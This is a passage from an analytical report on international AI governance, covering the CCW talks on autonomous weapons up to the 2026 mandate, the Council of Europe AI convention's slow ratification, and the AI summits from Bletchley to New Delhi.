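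Shaffer and Pollack expected that when powerful states disagree, each would promote rules in the forum that suits it and use them to counter the other's rules. Their example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. The Codex Alimentarius, a joint body of the FAO and the World Health Organization, writes voluntary food standards. Because governments can rely on those standards in WTO disputes, the two sides began to bargain over them as hard as over a treaty, and the talks on modified food stalled. The WTO became more cautious. Its 2006 ruling on European restrictions ran to more than a thousand pages but avoided deciding whether modified foods are safe.

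The dispute over cultural goods shows that a voluntary text can both lead to one treaty and be used to counter another. The EU and its allies wanted to protect subsidies and quotas for films and broadcasting from WTO rules. They obtained a non-binding declaration from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 2001, and then a convention in 2005, despite American opposition. Shaffer and Pollack note that the convention provides only for voluntary conciliation of disputes, which makes it softer in that respect than the WTO rules it was meant to counter. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found a similar conflict in security law, where governments and campaigners used non-binding statements on humanitarian intervention against long-standing limits on the use of force, leaving it less certain what the law allows.

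Shaffer and Pollack illustrated their hypotheses with cases, which they called an initial exploration. They did not sample voluntary texts and count how many became binding. The table below also cannot show how common either outcome is, because it sets out seven texts that fit one side of the argument or the other.

| Voluntary text | Binding text that followed | Years between them | Positions of the main states |
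|---|---|---|---|
| UN declaration on outer space, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 3 | United States and Soviet Union agreed |
| Consent procedure for pesticides, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 9 | Most exporters and importers agreed |
| OECD recommendation on bribery, 1994 | OECD convention, 1997 | 3 | United States led; European governments came to agree |
| UNESCO declaration on cultural diversity, 2001 | UNESCO convention, 2005 | 4 | EU and most others agreed; United States opposed |
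| Forest principles, 1992 | None | 34 so far | Divided, with the United States and Brazil later both opposed |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | None | 11 so far | Russia wants a treaty; United States does not |
| EU draft code for space, 2008 | None; the code itself failed | 18 so far | United States and EU against Russia and China over what to restrict |

### What separates the two outcomes

In the first four cases, the states whose cooperation the rule required had come to want similar things. They did not always include every major power. The cultural convention could go ahead without the United States because its purpose was to protect the policies of the states that joined. A treaty on space weapons without the United States, or one on forests without Brazil, would leave out much of what it was supposed to control. A treaty on frontier AI would most need the United States and China.

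The content of the voluntary text matters too. The pesticide procedure specified what officials should send, to whom, and what to do with the reply, so negotiators could see which parts worked before making them law. The space declaration was much more general, but its principles were definite enough to copy into a treaty. The Forum on Forests set goals that no particular state had to meet, so its members learned little about what a binding duty would involve.

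Voluntary tracks that lead to treaties also tend to include a decision to negotiate binding rules. The 1992 Rio summit failed to produce a forest treaty but called for a binding version of the pesticide procedure by 2000. The FAO and the UN Environment Programme then authorised negotiations, which began in 1996 and took two years. On forests, delegates in 2005 promised only to discuss a voluntary code at some later date. The cyber Mechanism has a review every five years but no date for deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, and any such decision would need consensus.

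These conditions are hard to separate, because governments that agree on a rule are also more likely to write it precisely and set a date for making it binding. Agreement among the necessary states probably matters most. A deadline would not have made the United States accept Russia's cyber treaty, and the space treaty needed only a short negotiation once the superpowers agreed. But a government that offers a voluntary text as a first step can agree to a date for considering a binding one. If it refuses, other states have reason to treat the voluntary text as its final offer.

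## What do the talks on autonomous weapons show?

States have spent longer discussing rules for autonomous weapons than for any other use of AI. Since 2014 they have met mainly in the CCW, whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus on a binding protocol against blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a text about autonomous weapons for two more years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

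### Six mandates in thirteen years

The table gives the operative words of the main mandates. It leaves out renewals that changed little.

| Year | Operative words | What the talks were to work on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss" | Questions about the technology | Three informal meetings, 2014 to 2016 |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on" | Possible recommendations on options | Eleven guiding principles, 2019 |
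| 2019 | "clarification, consideration and development" | Aspects of a framework of rules and practice | No agreed recommendations by 2021 |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate" | Possible measures | Reports without new rules |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate" | Elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
| 2026 | "elaborate" | An instrument whose legal form is open | Due in 2028 |

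The first mandate only asked a chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The parties held two more such meetings, then set up a group of governmental experts, open to every party, through Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, in a working paper listed by UNODA. Its title follows, almost word for word, that of a 2006 paper on cluster munitions that Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others submitted to the same forum, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006). Both proposals failed. According to the Russian news site Saint-Petersburg.ru, 26 of the 88 countries at the 2018 talks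 opposed autonomous weapons, and Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that did not support the proposal.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a human must have over an attack.

The group was to turn this into recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but could not agree on any. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference for an ambitious plan. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that Russia, India and the United States were among those doubting the need for a treaty, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*. The parties agreed only to keep talking, under a mandate reproduced in United Nations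 (2022). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. It hoped that treaty negotiations would start in 2022, but they did not.

The word "instrument" entered the mandate in November 2023. It can mean a treaty or a voluntary text, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) repeats, let each side interpret it in its own way. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, held members to the mandate's wording. When he opened the last session, he said they were to produce a set of elements: "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations transcript).

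With each mandate, the subject of the work moved closer to a treaty, from questions to options, measures, elements and finally an instrument. Each step took more than two years on average. Each new mandate let states that wanted a treaty point to progress without requiring the states that opposed one to accept that the result would be binding.

### The elements of September 2026

In den Bosch combined the states' proposals in a single draft and revised it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and also held informal consultations. It adopted the elements by consensus at the end of its last session, on the night of 4 September 2026.

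He presented them to other diplomats the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript, which is not an official record. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a description that the American delegate said had "long eluded" the group. They require human judgement and control so that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. They also cover accountability and ways to reduce risk.

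Much of the chair's draft was cut. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability would help investigators find out why a weapon selected a target. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Brazil's delegate complained that the language on prohibitions had become weaker.

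The earlier model of five states predicts this kind of weakening under consensus. Most delegations that wanted more still accepted the elements as a sufficient basis for negotiations. They had some reason to, because a failed session would have left the review conference with nothing to build on.

States then disagreed about whether to resolve the gaps before negotiating. The United States told the September meeting that the group needed longer to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. Ireland was disappointed to lose such reviews from the elements but thought states could settle the matter while negotiating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, likewise asked states not to use the open questions as a reason for delay. France wanted experts to study modified systems further but was willing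 to do this under a mandate to negotiate.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew during the year. In November 2025, 44 parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, backed a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states in August, 66 of them CCW parties. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.

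Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted the mandate to last one year.

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reporting on the week by Politico and the American broadcaster NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Even the states that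 had signed the 2025 joint paper wanted different things. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany avoided the word "protocol".

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. The group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. According to Anews, a Turkish outlet, the group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take and whether to make it a protocol to the convention.

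The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the replacement was "develop"; the Associated Press and Politico report "elaborate". Both words may be translations of the French *élaborer*.

The change of verb matters less than it may seem. The UN cybercrime convention came from a mandate to "elaborate" it, while talks under the CCW's 2007 mandate to "negotiate" on cluster munitions produced no treaty. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, and the committee could vote. The new CCW mandate leaves the form of the outcome open, and the group still needs consensus.

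A mandate to negotiate a treaty might have passed if the decision had required only a two-thirds vote. Anews reported that Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty during the conference. A two-thirds majority of the 128 parties is 86, so the result would have depended on how many of those countries were parties.

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can require the depositary to convene a conference on a new protocol. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore listed this in a paper on the options, and in September Panama suggested that states explore it. By then 70 parties supported negotiations, more than the 65 needed for a majority. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as" the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A single objector could therefore probably still block the protocol.

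### Progress or postponement?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". She admitted that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said that the path to one was "still open", as Anews reports. She urged states to aim for the strongest possible text. She was also disappointed that disputes over procedure had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules.

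The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they did agree on "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The CCW's history gives Nakamitsu's view some support. In 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, without saying whether it would be binding, and in November 2003 they adopted it as a protocol. Norway cited that mandate as a model in September. But the mandate led to a binding protocol because the reluctant states came to accept one. Neither Russia nor the United States has come to accept a binding text on autonomous weapons, and both can still refuse in 2028.

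The new mandate requires the group to make a recommendation on legal form, which makes the question harder to avoid. The group could still recommend a voluntary text, or fail to agree and ask for more time. Austria had warned before the conference that more deliberation would not resolve the issues still open. The two extra years could also make a ban harder to agree on if campaigners are right that armed forces have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, because a state that has built its forces around a weapon has more to lose from a ban than one still developing it. But outsiders often cannot tell how far a human took part in a particular attack, so it is uncertain how widespread these weapons are.

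### The tracks outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states voted for it, five voted against, and eight abstained. The votes were 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and 156 to 5 with eight abstentions in 2025. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states approved a resolution that called for states to negotiate an instrument. The number of states in favor has stayed almost level, and it has been well above the number of CCW members each year.

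Two major powers changed their votes during these years. India voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained on the 2024 one. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, then opposed the 2025 one after a change of government. Russia voted against all three.

The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members, including dozens of states outside the CCW. Delegates met in private and did not negotiate a text. According to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*, Guterres used the meeting to repeat his 2026 deadline.

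The Assembly probably pushed the CCW forward in 2023, as Norway's talks on cluster munitions had in 2007. The Assembly's committee voted on 1 November, and about two weeks later the CCW's parties agreed on a mandate that mentioned an instrument for the first time. But the main evidence is the timing, and a joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC that October may also have contributed.

Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) offers a less favourable explanation, claiming that some states wanted a long CCW mandate because it would hold back work in the General Assembly, where they had no veto. This is a campaign's inference about motive, and it cites no internal document. But the effect was much as the campaign feared. While the CCW group worked on its elements, the Assembly continued to address the subject without opening treaty talks of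 its own. The CCW talks gave states a reason to wait before negotiating in the Assembly. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 may well have the same effect.

The United States launched a voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It covers all military uses of AI. Under it, governments should review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

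The declaration looks like the voluntary substitute described earlier, but there is little sign that it reduced demand for a treaty. France and Germany endorsed it and later signed the joint paper in favour of negotiations. The United States had already opposed binding rules for at least five years before the declaration. The declaration may have given Washington something to offer in place of a treaty, but the United States would probably have refused one anyway.

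The Netherlands and South Korea began another voluntary process in the same month. Their summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) invite governments, companies and researchers to discuss military AI outside the UN. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. A similar number supported a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

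There is little reason to blame these summits for the slow pace in Geneva. The Netherlands founded REAIM, and a Dutch ambassador also led the CCW's experts to their agreed elements. Support fell between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, which suggests that the United States and China are now reluctant to endorse even non-binding texts. If so, fear of legal duties only partly explains their reluctance.

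### Were the objecting states stalling?

Russia openly says it does not want a treaty. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that such weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how its own forces exercise human control. He wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Russia took the same view in the General Assembly, so its position did not depend on the forum.

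Russia's conduct on procedure is harder to defend. It calls the CCW the best platform for discussing autonomous weapons and says that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) even called the CCW's expert group the best forum for discussing military AI in general, although the group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons. Yet Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, reports that at the parties' annual meeting in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if others accepted limits on observers, and the meeting had to take place informally. Russia raised similar objections in November 2026.

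Disputes over attendance by the EU and campaign groups used up time in the forum that Russia says it prefers, and this is the clearest sign of stalling in the record. Russia may regard the EU and many of these groups as hostile, but attending gives them no vote. The evidence is limited, because Russia joined the consensus on both the elements and the new mandate. Russia is also not responsible for every lost day. The parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, which does not blame a single state for this.

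The American case looks more like dilution. The United States argues that the laws of war already apply, that states need to work out in more detail how they apply, and that the technology is changing quickly. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups, so it is unlikely to have wanted only to avoid work. But two months later it proposed five years of talks that could end only in optional guidelines, so a state hoping for a treaty would have gained nothing by waiting.

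American conduct comes closest to failing the first test, which is whether a position changes with the forum. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for systems to be traceable and reliable, and the Political Declaration calls for methods that defence staff can audit. In Geneva, the United States was among the states whose demands weakened the elements, which lost their references to traceability and reliability. Human Rights Watch does not say which government asked for which cut, and the US administration had changed by then. There is also an ordinary explanation, which is that a government may follow a practice at home without wanting foreign courts or rivals to hold it to that practice.

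India's main argument is about security. Its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or delay peaceful research. India also opposes parallel mandates, which explains its unease with the General Assembly. It asked for "sufficient time" to continue deliberations but named no date, so it partly meets the third test, supporting talks while avoiding a deadline. But it has been open about its doubts about new rules, and in New York it moved from opposing to abstaining. Its neighbour Pakistan, which faces many of the same threats, supports negotiations.

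There is less evidence about Israel. It has argued in past sessions that autonomous weapons could be more precise and help armies obey the law. In September it called the CCW the most appropriate forum, stressed that the elements did not prejudge the form of any instrument, and said it was ready to continue. The EU diplomats who spoke to Politico listed it among the states resisting binding rules. This amounts to opposition, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Israel obstructed procedure or went back on terms it had asked for.

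Many supporters of a treaty also prefer the CCW, so this preference is not itself a sign of bad faith. South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate and in the same statement warned against moving the subject elsewhere. Brazil said the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules. Singapore explained the reasoning most fully, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if it left out the states most able to build these weapons. The consensus rule kept these governments from opening negotiations in Geneva. They could have followed the Ottawa and Oslo examples, but they have so far chosen to wait for the states that refuse to negotiate.

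## Why is the first binding AI treaty not yet in force?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is not yet in force because only the European Union has ratified it, although governments on four continents have signed it. The Council finished the treaty, which covers civilian AI, in May 2024. The drafting committee took about two years, and the United States, Russia and China had no vote on it. The talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, have yet to produce a treaty.

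### What the convention requires

The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the capabilities or computing power of frontier models, or provide for outside inspection of the companies that build them. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the convention "does not regulate technology". Its parties agree to apply their existing duties, such as those on privacy and equal treatment, to how people develop and use AI systems.

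Governments must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and act on what they find. They must also be able to ban particular uses. If a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, a refused applicant should be able to complain to an authority and to learn enough about the system to contest the decision.

The rules differ for a bank that uses the same system for loans. Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own duties or by taking other measures.

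Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025) explains that the convention does not cover national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model in training would usually fall under this exclusion. Article 16 calls for testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate", and it lets each party choose the test.

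Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will review how governments carry it out. It can hold public hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot punish a state that ignores them.

### Who weakened the text

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces the negotiations through documents, press reports and seven interviews. The unnamed interviewees include a government negotiator, a Commission official and a campaigner. Much of the evidence on motives therefore comes from people who made the compromises and may want to defend them.

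A preparatory committee recommended a binding treaty in 2020, but a consultation the next year showed disagreement over whether to regulate companies directly. The drafting committee published several versions from February 2023. Governments had still not finished scrutinising any of the provisions in the December 2023 version (Council of Europe, 2023). The table compares what the main participants wanted with what they adopted.

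| Subject | Who wanted wider coverage | Who wanted narrower coverage | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | European Commission and campaign groups: cover companies unless a state opts out | United States, Canada, Japan and Britain: cover them only if a state opts in | Each party must address the risks but chooses how |
| National security | United States and campaign groups | European Commission, on behalf of EU governments | Exempt, on the understanding that states respect international law |
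| Research and development | Campaign groups | Most governments | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little domestic law to support a wider promise. Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in model. The treaty's wording is slightly stronger than an opt-in, because every party must address risks from private-sector AI and declare how it will do so. But a government could argue that its existing consumer law is enough.

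The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government with a poor human-rights record, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits in that area. The Commission refused because EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had given it no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually gave way, but its push for wider coverage suggests that it did not simply want a weak treaty.

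The negotiators accepted a weaker text because they expected more states to join it. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred wide membership to strict terms, and the Commission shared that preference even as it fought for the opt-out model. The concession on companies mattered little to the EU, since its own AI Act would regulate them anyway. Campaign groups objected that most of the risks to human rights came from the private sector. Companies seem to have had few worries about the text. Their attendance at the main meetings fell considerably after the committee released its July 2023 draft, and American firms expected no new rules from the treaty.

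The United States had no vote. Only the 46 member states could decide, and they accepted its main demand because they wanted it to sign. Moving talks to a body without a great-power veto therefore does not stop a treaty from being weakened if the members think one outsider is indispensable. The committee did avoid the widest disagreements over human rights, because China, India and Russia did not take part.

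The Commission also delayed the talks. The committee first met in April 2022, but Commission officials slowed the work until EU governments gave them a mandate that November. They wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which the EU was still writing. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The delay was deliberate, but the evidence that the Commission was stalling is weak. It had a specific reason, negotiated once it had its mandate, and later proposed that the EU ratify the treaty.

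### One ratification in two years

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would follow quickly, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the treaty would probably enter into force in 2025.

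The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU had ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three.

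The EU also signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which appears separately in the database. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, but in practice the three ratifications will have to come from the Council's 19 other members. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The convention does not need ratification by any particular state, unlike the test ban treaty. For example, ratification by Andorra, Iceland, San Marino and Canada would bring it into force.

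The delay keeps out states that took no part in the drafting. They cannot join until the convention is in force, and even then the existing parties must agree unanimously to invite them, according to the law journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea are among the countries that have shown interest in observing the Council of Europe's work on AI, as Hoxtell reports, but none of them can join the convention yet.

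### Does credit for signing explain the delay?

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, summarised his argument in September 2026. The convention is hard law because it is a treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty before the treaty's duties apply to it. Until then, its only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

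Ratifying the convention earns a government less additional credit than signing it did, and could have greater drawbacks. It would help establish the Conference of the Parties, which could over time develop shared expectations about what the convention's broad terms require. Governments that treat AI as a matter of industrial and security policy may not want this, especially if their competitors have not accepted the same duties.

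The record partly fits this account. Twenty states have signed and none has ratified. Four of them signed between December 2025 and June 2026, when ratifications were already clearly slow. But the record would look the same if every government intended to ratify and took a long time to do it. Portfolio also lists parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries, legal checks and the preparation of new domestic laws as possible causes of delay.

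In October 2026 the AI convention had been open for signature for 25 months, a total delay that was not unusual compared with earlier Council of Europe treaties. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, took 31 months to enter into force. The data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985.

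The AI convention has few ratifications, however. The Budapest Convention already had four after 25 months. The EU's role explains much of the difference. The first five states to ratify the Budapest Convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all except Albania are now EU members. The EU acts for its members on the AI convention, so the group that supplied most of the early Budapest ratifications has supplied only one this time.

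The EU itself took 20 months, although it already had a detailed law for carrying out the convention. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. Overlap with the AI Act made ratification easier for the EU. It may slow other signatories that hope to join the EU or follow its market rules, because they have a reason to adapt to the AI Act first. This is only a plausible inference, since none of these governments gives that reason in the accounts above.

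Jimoh's account fits some signatories better than others. Andorra and San Marino signed on the first day, build no frontier models and have little to lose from the Conference's recommendations. Their small civil services explain the delay better than fear of competitors does. When Norway signed, it declared that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies, which was more than it needed to do to earn credit. Jimoh's account is more convincing for Britain, Canada and Japan, which have AI industries to protect. But Britain took more than nine years to ratify the Budapest Convention, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen, so two years without ratification is weak evidence of what they intend.

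States also have a reason to ratify early, because the convention lets the Conference's first members set its rules of procedure. A member of the drafting committee's bureau told Hoxtell that some states might join to influence those rules. A similar incentive helped the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only once it was close to entering into force. The AI convention still needs four ratifications, so a government can wait and still be among the first members.

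### What the concessions bought

The four governments that pressed for the opt-in model, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, all signed the convention. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the drafting, and five of them have signed. The concession on private companies probably helped win signatures.

It has not yet brought a binding commitment from any of them. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, whose administration rescinded the executive order that had shaped the American position. As with the test ban treaty, writing the text to suit the United States did not secure its ratification. The negotiators knew in March 2024 that a signature would leave the next president free not to ratify, though they could not have known who would win that year's election.

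Every state that joins can still choose the weaker rule on companies. By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would handle companies. The EU will apply the convention's duties to them through the AI Act, Norway will also apply the duties, and Ukraine will take other measures. The concession has therefore changed little for companies in the EU. It could matter more in countries without their own AI law, where a stricter treaty would have obliged governments to write one.

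The exemption for national security achieved more, because the EU would probably not have joined without it. The Commission had no mandate to accept a treaty that covered national security. The EU, which demanded the exemption, is the only participant to have ratified the treaty so far. The United States, which argued against the exemption, is among those that have not.

The convention was never designed to limit frontier AI, so neither concession removed such a limit. Canada, Japan and Norway have since endorsed a voluntary French-led statement that does address frontier models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. It calls for common risk management and early warning of serious incidents in which AI systems escape control. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it.

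## What have the AI summits and the United Nations bodies asked of states?

Unlike the Council of Europe's negotiators, governments at the AI summits discussed frontier models from the start, but they have adopted only voluntary texts. The two UN bodies created in 2025 cannot adopt rules.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including the United States and China, according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, in a passage that IT-Online reproduces. The countries themselves promised much less. They agreed to look for risks of shared concern and build a common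 scientific understanding of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further, agreeing with nine companies that government agencies would test new models before and after release, Pinsent Masons reports. China was not part of this agreement, although its vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, had told the summit that people should be able to review, monitor and trace AI systems, according to Courthouse News.

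The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, again produced one text for a small group and another for a larger one. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. One of these texts concerned cooperation between the public institutes that study AI safety, but its wording was soft. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the list of steps, which included sharing information about models, began "These steps may include".

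In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that "severe risks could be posed" if frontier AI could meaningfully help non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statement does not list China as a signatory. The ministers also aimed to propose, in time for the next summit, thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies promised to publish, by the same date, their own rules for managing severe risks.

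The statement governments adopted in Paris in February 2025 did not include the thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). Safety had become one of many priorities. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists them, starting with wider access to AI and including innovation and avoiding market concentration. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits but did not report whether anyone had kept them. Only some companies had published their rules by then.

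The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. American officials objected to regulation they thought would hold AI back. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how many governments wanted a weaker text.

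India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. They called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, but most of the text dealt with access, skills, energy and economic growth. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

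| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absences | Strongest words on frontier risk | Did governments check earlier promises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | First summit |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | "severe risks could be posed" by help with chemical or biological weapons | No formal check |
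| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | United States, Britain | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | No; the promised thresholds were missing |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | None among the leading AI powers | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust | No formal check |

Attention to frontier risk in these texts fell after Seoul. The Seoul ministers named a specific capability and the harm it could do, which a later negotiator could have turned into a rule. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain nothing comparable. The number of signatories rose as the wording on frontier risk weakened, much as the earlier model of five states would predict for a text that has to suit everyone.

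The change could have happened without anyone stalling. Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate, and many care more about whether their citizens will have access to AI. France and India built their summits around subjects those governments cared about. But the summits lost the only work that had a deadline, and no government had to explain why.

Bletchley's most durable result was the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned there. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and an interim version came out before Seoul, a full one before Paris and a second edition before New Delhi. The safety institutes also formed a network after Seoul and have run joint tests. Governments kept both promises, but neither restricts developers.

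The G7's 11-point Hiroshima code for developers, issued in 2023, has slightly more follow-up than the summit declarations. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own reports on how they apply the code. Outsiders can compare these reports, but reporting is voluntary and nobody inspects the companies' models to check the reports.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

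The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss policy (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, said its members had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still wanted help building their own AI capacity. Both bodies therefore deal with development as well as safety.

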